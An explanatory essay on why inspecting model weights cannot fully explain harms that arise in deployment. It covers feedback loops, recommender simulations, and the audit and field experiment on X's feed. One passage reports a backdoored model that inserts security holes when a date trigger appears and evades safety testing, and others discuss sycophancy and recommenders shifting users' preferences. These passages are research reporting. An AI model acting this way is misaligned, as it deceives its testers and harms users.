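# Why inspecting model weights cannot fully explain harms that emerge in deployment

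## Weights, deployed systems and what it means to explain a harm

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns text into a reply. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and observe the calculation as it runs, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Interpretability research uses this access to explain why models behave as they do.

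Some harms from AI systems appear only when many people use them or when someone uses them for a long time. Users rate answers, and a company trains the next version on the ratings. People watch what a recommender offers and come to want more of it. A prompt that gets a striking answer spreads from one user to thousands. Someone talks to a chatbot for weeks and becomes more confident in a false belief. The model contributes to all of these, but so do factors outside its weights. How much interpretability can explain depends on what the weights determine and what we require of an explanation.

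### Weights, activations and context

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, until someone trains the model again. Activations are the temporary internal values the model computes while it processes a particular input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights, roughly, as implementing algorithms that take in data and transform the activations step by step to produce an output.

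That data is the context, which Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into the model when it produces an output. The user's latest message is often a small part of it. Before that message, there may be a system prompt with instructions from the operator, the business that runs the product. The context can also include the conversation so far, documents retrieved by a search, and notes the software saved in an earlier session. The software assembles the context anew each time the model runs, so two people who type the same question into the same product may be giving the model quite different inputs.

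A disposition is what a model with given weights tends to do in a given kind of context. One model can have dispositions that look incompatible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the context gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the sabotage, and testers who never changed the year would have passed the model as safe. Yet a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, so internal access revealed something that ordinary testing would have missed.

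Much of this research follows a routine that Sharkey and colleagues compare to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They usually look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to one concept, rather than single neurons, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. They then trace circuits, the routes by which features and other components interact to produce an output.

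Researchers test a component's role in a behaviour by intervening on it. To find out whether the component is necessary, they remove it and see whether the behaviour goes away (ablation). To find out whether it is sufficient, they copy its activation from a run in which the behaviour occurs into one in which it does not, and see whether the behaviour appears (patching). Barez and colleagues make intervention part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, since information can be present in the activations without the model using it. The findings are sometimes odd. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than by carrying digits as a person might. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. They have since used similar tools to study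 sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

### The system around the model

An AI model is a component of an information system, according to the *Glossary* that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published with a report on AI assurance. The deployed system consists of the model, its instructions, memory, interface, ranking and update process, and the people who use it. Four formulas describe how it runs.

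> y ~ f(w, c)

The weights w and the context c together determine the probability of each possible output, and the output y is drawn at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

> c = (instructions, history, memory, retrieved text, message)

The operator writes the instructions and the user types the message. The history and memory come from earlier exchanges, and the retrieved text may come from a search.

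> u′ = g(u, y)

Here u is the user's state, meaning what that person believes, feels and is likely to type next, and u′ is that state after the person reads the output. Nobody has written down g, the function that describes this change. It differs from person to person, and the weights do not contain it because it is a fact about people.

> w′ = train(w, logs)

The new weights w′ come from training the old weights further on production logs, which are records of real use of a deployed system. The logs often affect the weights through a reward signal, a score that training uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. This score can come from users clicking a thumbs-up button.

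Interpretability studies f for a given set of weights. The rest of the system matters because the formulas connect in two places, and each connection creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the inputs or training data it later receives. The first loop runs through the user. An answer changes what the user thinks, which shapes their next message, and that message enters the next context. This can happen dozens of times in an evening without any change to the weights. The second loop runs through retraining. Users react to answers, their reactions go into the logs, and retraining on those logs changes the weights for everyone.

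Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such loops by the part of the system that an output acts on. They call the loop through the user an individual feedback loop and the loop through retraining an ML (machine learning) model feedback loop. They add that retraining closes a loop only if the new data depend on the system's earlier outputs. A lender that learns about repayment only from the people it lent to is in a loop. So is a chatbot company that trains on ratings, because users can rate only the answers they got. Retraining a model on newly bought textbooks would not close a loop.

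A system's outputs can also change who uses it, which Pagan and colleagues call a sampling loop. Speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers may drive them away. The remaining recordings then come from native speakers, and the next model may serve the people who left even worse. However, Pagan and colleagues also find that some loops reduce a bias.

A feedback loop can also make accurate weights out of date. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for learning systems, gives the example of a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail, which may at first predict clicks very well. Once a recommender acts on that pattern, makers of poor videos start adding famous faces, and the pattern weakens. Someone who inspected the recommender would find an accurate record of how viewers used to behave. A loop can also make predictions more accurate. *A Mathematical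 Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) treats repeated retraining as a dynamical system and includes a lemma on positive loops in which prediction errors tend towards zero. Errors in such a loop may fall because users have moved towards the predictions, not because the model predicts users better than it did before.

Deployed models can be retrained quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has reported that it needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its suggestion model and collect the user data for the next training step. Cursor also describes catching a problem in the behaviour of its coding agent, Composer, through monitoring and changing the reward function to correct it. When models change this quickly, the weights that an investigator examines may no longer be the ones that produced the harm. Barez and colleagues make the same point about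 safety tests, whose results describe an earlier version of the model once it updates after release.

### What counts as an explanation

Calling one thing the cause of another means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, the drug helped only if the patient would have recovered more slowly, or not at all, without it. Researchers can make this comparison directly inside a model by running the same input twice, changing one component the second time and keeping everything else the same. They cannot make a person live the same month twice, so they usually run an A/B test instead, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and comparing the results.

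Usage records alone do not fill this gap, however many there are. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom these people would have asked instead.

People who ask why an AI system did harm may want an answer to any of these:

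- The mechanism question: how does the model compute this output from this input?
- The origin question: why did training give the model this disposition?
- The occurrence question: why did the harm happen to these people, at this time and on this scale?

Answering the mechanism question requires comparing two runs of one model, as ablation and patching do. Observing the model from outside is a poor substitute, because two models can give the same answers through different internal processes.

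Determining where a behaviour came from requires comparing two training runs. The weights are the product of training, but they don't record which examples or rewards produced which tendency. Researchers can estimate how much a given training example contributed to an output, but they need the training data as well as the model. Barez and colleagues do not count these methods as mechanistic analysis, though they report that researchers increasingly combine the two, examining the model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check it.

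Even a company with full access to its models may lack the comparison it needs to explain a change in their behavior. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship dilemmas, then tested it on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, it was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had the weights of both models but declined to say how much the new training data had contributed, because many other things had changed between the two and it had no model that differed only in that data.

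Explaining why a harm occurred means comparing what happened with what would have happened under other conditions, perhaps with the same model in both cases. For example, an investigator might ask whether the harm would have happened with different instructions in the system prompt, a month earlier, or to people who used the product less. Logs, dates and experiments on users can help answer such questions.

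Biologists have long separated questions in a similar way. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapts a scheme from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who asked how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. A complete explanation of a bird's song, for example, includes both what the bird learned and the history of its species. The mechanism and origin questions correspond fairly well to Tinbergen's questions about mechanism and development. However, Rahwan and colleagues say that a mechanism depends on both an algorithm and its environment, so the way a driverless car changes lanes depends partly on its sensors and steering. The mechanism question as stated above is narrower because it takes the input as given, and the occurrence question covers how that input came about.

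### An invented example

Suppose that many users of a chatbot hold the same false belief, say that some harmless food is poisonous. When a user insists on the belief, the model endorses it 80% of the time. When a user merely asks, the model endorses it 10% of the time. In an ordinary week 5% of these users insist, and the overall rate of endorsement is

> 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%

Then a popular video advises people to stand firm until the chatbot admits the truth, and the share who insist goes up to 40%:

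> 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 10% = 38%

The rate has nearly tripled and not one weight has changed. The weights fix the two conditional rates, 80% and 10%, but they do not fix the mix of users. A team with perfect interpretability tools could examine the model in both weeks, get identical results, and have no way of learning about the video. (Strictly, the weights fix a probability for each exact context, and the 80% is an average over all the ways in which these users insist. If the video taught people a more effective wording, that figure would move as well.)

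Interpretability can still explain part of the harm. Users' insistence matters only because of the 70-point gap between the two rates, and that gap is a property of the model. Inspecting the model's internals might show how the gap arises. Pressure from the user could change the model's internal representation of the facts, or it could change only the reply. A repair that reduced the 80% rate to 10% would keep the overall rate at 10% however often users insisted.

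Inspection also helps prevent a wrong explanation. A rise to 38% could equally come from an update that made the model endorse the belief about 36% of the time for users who merely asked, while insisters remained 5% of users. Checking the endorsement rate separately for each group would show whether the model or the mix of users had changed.

In the bad week, the rate would have been 10% instead of 38% if nobody had insisted, or if the model had treated insistent users like everyone else. Either change alone would have removed the same 28 points, because those cases required both insistent users and a model that treated them differently, so dividing the 38% into a model's share and a users' share would also be a mistake.

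In Anthropic's study, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Relationship conversations also had a much higher rate of sycophancy, 25% compared with 9% for guidance as a whole. The extra pushback alone would explain little of this gap. If the rates of 18% and 9% held in every domain, six more percentage points of pushback would add only about half a point of sycophancy.

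Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, perhaps the kind of pushback or the way the model handles a one-sided account of a quarrel. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when a user pushes back and it has heard only one side. Part of that explanation is about mechanism, and researchers could test that part by looking inside the model.

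## Recommenders that change the tastes they learn from

A recommender picks a few items to show a user from thousands or millions of videos, songs, products or news stories. Most recommenders learn from clicks, purchases or viewing time, because people seldom rate things. The system scores the available items for each user, shows the highest-scoring ones and logs what the user clicks. Later the company retrains the model on the log, and the new scores determine what the user sees next.

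The review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) treats this as a standard case of the loop through retraining, because only the items shown can get clicks. If a song is never shown to someone who would have loved it, the data contain no record of that preference. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) found that training on such data makes users behave increasingly alike with each cycle. The users whose behaviour converged most also benefited least from the recommendations.

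A recommender can narrow what it shows without changing anyone's taste. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) separate two effects that are often confused. They use "filter bubble" when the system shows a narrower range of items, and "echo chamber" when repeated exposure changes the user's interests. A person in a filter bubble may still have broad tastes and would click on other things if they appeared. A more varied feed would help that person at once, but it might do little for someone whose interests have already changed.

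### An urn with two topics

Suppose a recommender covers two topics, A and B, and starts with one past click on each. In each round it shows one topic, chosen at random in proportion to past clicks. The user always clicks it, which adds one to that topic's count. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

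The first round is a coin toss. If A comes up, the counts are 2 and 1, so A has a two-thirds chance in the second round, and if it comes up again its chance rises to three quarters. To find the probability of a particular sequence of 100 clicks, k of them on A, we multiply the chances along the way. The denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 101. The clicks on A contribute the numerators 1 to k, and the clicks on B contribute 1 to 100 − k, whatever the order. Each such sequence therefore has probability k! (100 − k)! / 101!, and there are 100! / (k! (100 − k)!) of them. Multiplying the two gives

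> P(k clicks on A) = 100! / 101! = 1/101

The k cancels, so all 101 possible splits are equally likely. In 22 of them, one topic gets at least 90 of the 100 clicks, so about 22% of users will end up with a profile that lopsided, even though the rule is the same for both topics and the users have no preference. If the recommender had tossed a fair coin in every round, the chance of such a profile would have been less than one in a quadrillion.

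Early chance clicks have the most effect on the final profile. The first click moves one topic's share of the counts from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The profile therefore settles, and then looks as stable as one that reflects a real taste.

Suppose a user's final counts are 91 for A and 11 for B. These two numbers are the only "weights" this recommender has, and they fully explain why it shows A 89% of the time, since 91/102 is 89%. But we can't tell from them whether the user liked A to begin with. A user with a fixed taste, who saw both topics in every round and picked A nine times out of ten, could have produced the same counts.

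Even with the full click sequences of a million people, an analyst could not tell a population with varied tastes from one with no tastes and a self-reinforcing recommender. If each person in the first population has a fixed probability p of choosing A, with the values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of a given sequence of 100 clicks, k of them on A, is the average of p^k (1 − p)^(100 − k) over all values of p. This equals k! (100 − k)! / 101!, the same as with the recommender.

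A record of what the recommender showed would help distinguish people with a real taste for A from users like those in the urn model, who never turn anything down. An experiment that showed everyone both topics equally often for a week would also help. People with a real taste for A would keep choosing it, while the others would click on B just as readily.

Inspecting the rule still helps us predict the kind of outcome. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) explains that if reinforcement grows less than proportionally with past clicks, the click shares even out, and if it grows more than proportionally, one item eventually gets all the clicks. A recommender that always shows the current favourite is an extreme case of the second kind, though we can't tell from its rule which item will get all the clicks.

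### When the user changes too

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models a user whose opinion moves towards what the recommender shows, whereas the users in the urn have no tastes that could change. The user's opinion moves in one direction in some possible histories and in the opposite direction in the others, and the eventual gap between these two groups does not depend on the user's original opinion. The recommender also gets more clicks than it would by choosing at random.

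Jiang and colleagues ask when such a change has no limit. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest μ in an item becomes μ′ after the system shows it once more:

> μ′ = (1 + k)μ + b

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially towards either obsession or loathing. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k no matter how often the item appears. Both k and b describe the user, and the recommender controls only how often the equation applies. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can speed up or slow down a runaway interest, but that whether interest runs away depends on the user's own dynamics. They also prove that when the changes are random, interest will eventually pass any bound if, roughly, it always has some chance of rising further when above a certain level and of falling further when below it.

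Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and 100 items for 5,000 steps, with the system showing five items at a time. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. They compared five recommenders. With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that repetition reinforced most. Random recommendations also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

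A recommender with exact data on the user's interests changed those interests faster than two standard methods that learned them from clicks. Anyone who inspected it would have found a perfect record of the user's current interests and no error to correct. Adding a little noise to its scores sped up the change, because it then recommended some items that reinforced the user's interests even more strongly, but larger amounts of noise slowed the change.

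The best remedies in the simulation were constant random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that no item came up too often. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) shows that with certain kinds of random noise in the user's interests, the feedback loop does not arise even when the set of items is fixed. Whether a platform needs these remedies therefore depends on its users.

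### Recommenders with a reason to shift people

In these models the change in taste is a side effect, but it can also raise the recommender's score by making users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training leads a system to exploit this effect. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would raise the score but the training method does not lead the system to adopt it.

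One of their tests was a game in which a learner cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. The training counted only the current round, so the learner should have defected, and with a basic training method it did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had been cooperating scored well because of their own earlier cooperation, so the procedure copied them. With large populations, cooperation often took over, although the reward was unchanged.

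Population-based training had a similar effect in a toy news recommender. The simulated readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and they returned more or less often depending on how much they liked the top story. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also made the readers' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their simulated readers, so the experiment is not evidence that real readers' interests drift. It is still relevant to the origin question, because the two systems had the same measure of success and differed only in how they were trained.

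In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before it goes live. They train a model of the user on records of what people saw and chose. The model infers the preferences behind those choices and predicts how they would develop under a new recommender. It also predicts how they would develop under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. A designer can then penalise a recommender for choosing items that users would not have valued under their initial preferences or under this "natural" development.

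Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. They made the users' choices less random for some preferences, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender optimised for | Preferences users ended up having | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
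|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender optimised for long-term engagement did best by the usual measure, but judged by their original tastes, users would have got nothing from what it led them to choose. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss.

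These figures come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how users' preferences changed. When they had to rely on the learned user model, it still ranked the recommenders correctly but could greatly overestimate their scores. It gave one unpenalised recommender a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. The method also has to assume how preferences produce clicks, because nobody can observe preferences directly. Training language models on users' ratings may create a similar incentive to change the people who rate them, and researchers have tested this with simulated users too.

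### Individual and collective diversity

More recent simulations start from real purchase records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people and simulated two further years of shopping, retraining seven recommenders every month. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a shopper picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few.

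As adoption rose from zero to 100%, the average shopper's Gini coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender, meaning that individual purchases became more evenly spread. Under most of the recommenders, shoppers' combined purchases became more concentrated. Both can happen at once. Suppose three customers each buy one coffee and nine of a favourite product, which is tea for the first, novels for the second and batteries for the third. If a recommender gets each of them to buy five coffees and five jars of vitamins instead, every basket becomes more balanced, but the shop now sells two products instead of four.

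The effect on purchases depended heavily on the recommender. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular products and made shoppers' purchases up to 110% more similar to one another. NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven recommenders, made them up to 33% less similar.

Four months later, the same group revised part of this account in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They ran eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. At the end of the two simulated years, higher adoption again tended to go with more diverse individual consumption, most clearly in music. But when the researchers fixed the adoption rate and followed the same users month by month, individual diversity fell under every recommender. The adoption rate affected how diverse users' consumption was at the start but had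 little effect on whether it then rose or fell.

Collective concentration depended on the setting. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption, while the changes on Last.fm were mild. The measure of individual diversity also overstated diversity in music somewhat, because it covers only items a person has already consumed. It can improve when someone divides their listening more evenly among familiar artists without discovering new ones.

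### The assumed user

The adoption rates in the 2026 simulation included zero, at which shoppers ignore the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues report that individual diversity declined over time at every rate, so at least part of the decline must come from how they modelled independent choice. When their simulated shoppers choose for themselves, 40% of the options come from the products they have bought most often and another 40% from the products most popular with everyone, which creates a feedback loop even without a recommender. Real shoppers may behave this way, but the simulation cannot test whether they do because the behaviour is built into it.

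Changing the assumption about how users react can reverse a model's result. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who notice their opinions drifting and respond by clicking less. In an example without friends' influence, a person's opinion after each click is 40% their original opinion, 20% their current one and 40% the recommended content. Someone who always clicks ends up halfway between their original opinion and the content. Someone who clicks less whenever the drift exceeds a limit short of that halfway point eventually stops clicking, and their opinion returns to where it began, even though the recommender shows both people the same content. When friends' influence is included, the second person's opinion may not return all the way, because friends who keep clicking pass on some of the content's influence.

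A simulation can show that a loop is possible under stated assumptions and compare designs or remedies far more cheaply and safely than a trial on the public. Even this use is fairly rare. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline without updating the model, and their own search of 347 papers found only 24 that tested a correction through repeated retraining or on live users. They also cite simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after many rounds.

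Researchers cannot use a simulation to discover the function g, which describes how a person changes after seeing an output, because they have to build some version of g into the simulation at the start. To find out how people respond, they need an experiment on real people, such as the seven-week one run on the feed of the social network X.

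## X's feed: published code and a seven-week experiment

X, formerly Twitter, has two feeds. In 2023 the "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab uses a recommender that adds posts from other accounts and decides the order. X has published parts of the recommender's code several times since March 2023, and the code shows how the system scores posts. In the summer of 2023, four academics ran an experiment on about 5,000 X users, without the company's help, to measure how the recommender affected them.

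### What X published

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the first release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that its design was standard. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to a tweet. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number, adds up the results and ranks the tweets by their totals. X also calls these multipliers weights in its documents, but the company chooses them and the model does not learn them.

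The release included code for training the models, but not the trained models or the data, which Narayanan says Twitter could not publish without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the recommender to see why it had shown someone a particular tweet. The multipliers were also missing from the code, because the company adjusts them often and stores them elsewhere, but Twitter published them separately.

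The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warns that their reach did not necessarily grow by the same factor. A higher score affects reach through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, so the gain could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an A/B test.

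Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined a large update from September 2025. They started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code until they reached something X had not released. They found 13 such missing components, including the ranking models and the real values of 30 multipliers, which all appear in the code as zero. They also found 36 references to missing settings in leftover 2023 code that the new feed never runs. An auditor who didn't check whether that code still ran could have reported mechanisms that X had already abandoned, such as filters against posts from "competitor" accounts.

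The 2025 code can also attach to each post a political-leaning label produced by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only to track statistics. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used the label for ranking, but they could not tell what X's unreleased services did with it.

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Its ranker, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, adapted from an early version of Grok. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) pointed out that the release did not include the trained model or any information about the training data. X had also removed the multipliers, citing security.

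Later releases filled some of these gaps. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the repository's main guide, announced a small trained version of Phoenix in an update note on 15 May. The model's documentation, *Phoenix*, says the small model was trained on the same engagement data as the production model, which is larger and is trained continuously. The two documents give different sizes for the small model. Anyone could now run the whole process from finding posts to ranking them, but the roughly 537,000 posts supplied were sports posts from a six-hour window, which are little use for studying politics.

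On 13 August X added the production multipliers and the code that trains and runs Phoenix, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian technology site. A like has a multiplier of 0.5, a reply 5, sharing a copied link 20 and a report to moderators −234. The day after the release, X's developers added a note that these numbers apply to predicted probabilities and not to actual likes or reports. If Phoenix gives a post a 10% chance of a like from a certain user, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, those three terms come to

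> 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.077

A post half as likely to get a like but three times as likely to get a reply would score about 0.152. The formula therefore strongly favours posts that get replies, although less than it once did. A reply now counts ten times as much as a like, compared with 27 times in the 2023 figures that Bekavac and Mayer cite.

Phoenix's production weights are still missing from the August release, according to the anonymous guide *What's missing*. Outsiders also have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and invite third parties to check that it matches the live system.

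### What the production weights would add

With the production weights and real inputs, a researcher could calculate how the model would score any post for any user, then change one thing at a time. Bekavac and Mayer suggest doing this for the paid checkmark, by scoring matched posts with and without it. The same approach could show whether the model favours one side in politics. None of the multipliers concerns politics, but a model could still learn to predict more replies to conservative posts, or to liberal ones. To find out whether the model uses political leaning to rank posts, which a survey of users could not show, researchers could look for a feature in the activations that tracks it and remove that feature to see whether the ranking changed.

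Finding out why the model had learned such a pattern would also require the training data. Narayanan argues that data matters much more than code here, because models trained on the same data with different methods will usually behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same method.

What a user's feed contained in a given week depends on what other people posted, whom the user followed and what the user had recently liked. The model receives all of this as context, so the weights would not show it. Even the small version of Phoenix takes in up to 127 items of a user's history. The production model also trains continuously, so a published copy would soon be out of date.

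A complete copy of the ranker could predict that someone will reply to a post about Ukraine, but not what that person will think about Ukraine seven weeks later.

### The experiment

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov. In a July 2023 survey, 76% said they already used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 for staying on it and completing a second survey. The 4,965 people who did so finished an average of seven weeks and one day after joining.

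This amounted to two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues compared the switchers in each group with the people in the same group who didn't switch.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who also installed a browser extension that checked the setting directly, compliance was 89%. The main analysis compares participants by assigned feed, including those who didn't keep to it. This keeps the groups comparable but probably slightly understates the effect of using the feed.

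The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 55% of it. Affective polarization means feeling warmer towards one's own party than towards the other. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
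|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
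| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

Views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, show this pattern. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 33% of those who stayed on it were classed as anti-Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, a difference of 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, the figure was 41% for those who stayed and 40% for those who left. Seven weeks of the algorithm brought new users to about the same level as existing users, for whom switching it off made little difference.

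The effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. But the sample was too small to test these differences reliably.

The browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts that each person would see on either feed. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while the liberal share rose only from 32% to 33%. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%, and posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The tilt towards conservative posts was therefore modest, and liberal posts were still about twice as common in both feeds. (Of the participants, 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans.)

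The researchers learned this without access to the model, but they could not determine why the algorithm promoted conservative posts. Musk's ownership cannot be the whole reason, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before the takeover. The boost for paying subscribers is another possible cause. If conservatives were more likely to subscribe in 2023, the boost would have promoted their posts even though it did not take politics into account. Someone inside X could have tested this by ranking the same posts again without the boost and checking whether the tilt disappeared.

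### Did the effect persist through follow lists?

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off did little because part of its effect remained in the list of accounts each person followed. For example, someone who follows a conservative activist after the algorithm shows them one of the activist's posts will still see that activist's posts after switching to the chronological feed. The follow list affects both feeds and is stored separately from the ranker's weights.

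To test this, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their account names. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on later followed a larger share of conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.31). The increase was similar for accounts of conservative activists, at 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32). Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

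The extension provides more direct evidence because it recorded what the chronological feed would show people even if they were using the algorithmic one. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed off it (2.6 to 15.5). The ranking rule was the same for both groups, so the difference most likely came from the accounts they followed. Data from before the experiment showed no such difference.

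This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm changed follow lists, but much weaker evidence that follow lists explain why views did not change back. The researchers randomised the feed, not the follow lists, so some participants may have changed their minds first and then followed accounts they agreed with. Someone whose views on Ukraine changed because of X might also keep the new views for seven weeks, whatever they read.

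Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had already been using it for some time, and the study has no record of whom they followed before they started using it. Their follow lists, like the click counts in the urn example, cannot show what they would have chosen without the recommender.

Another weakness is the small sample. Only 556 of the people whose lists the researchers collected had started on the chronological feed, and the confidence intervals range from almost no effect to a considerable one.

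The two groups had also chosen their original feeds themselves. Chronological users were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a change.

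Chance is a less likely explanation for the asymmetry because the group that could switch the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on. For the combined measure of attitudes, the published estimate of the effect of switching it off implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12, so the interval excludes even a reversal half that size.

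A better test would switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for several weeks, then switch them all back. For a random half, the researchers would also undo any follows those users had added during those weeks. If follow lists sustain the effect, the political views of that half should shift back more than those of the other half.

### Other experiments on feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but Guess's team detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

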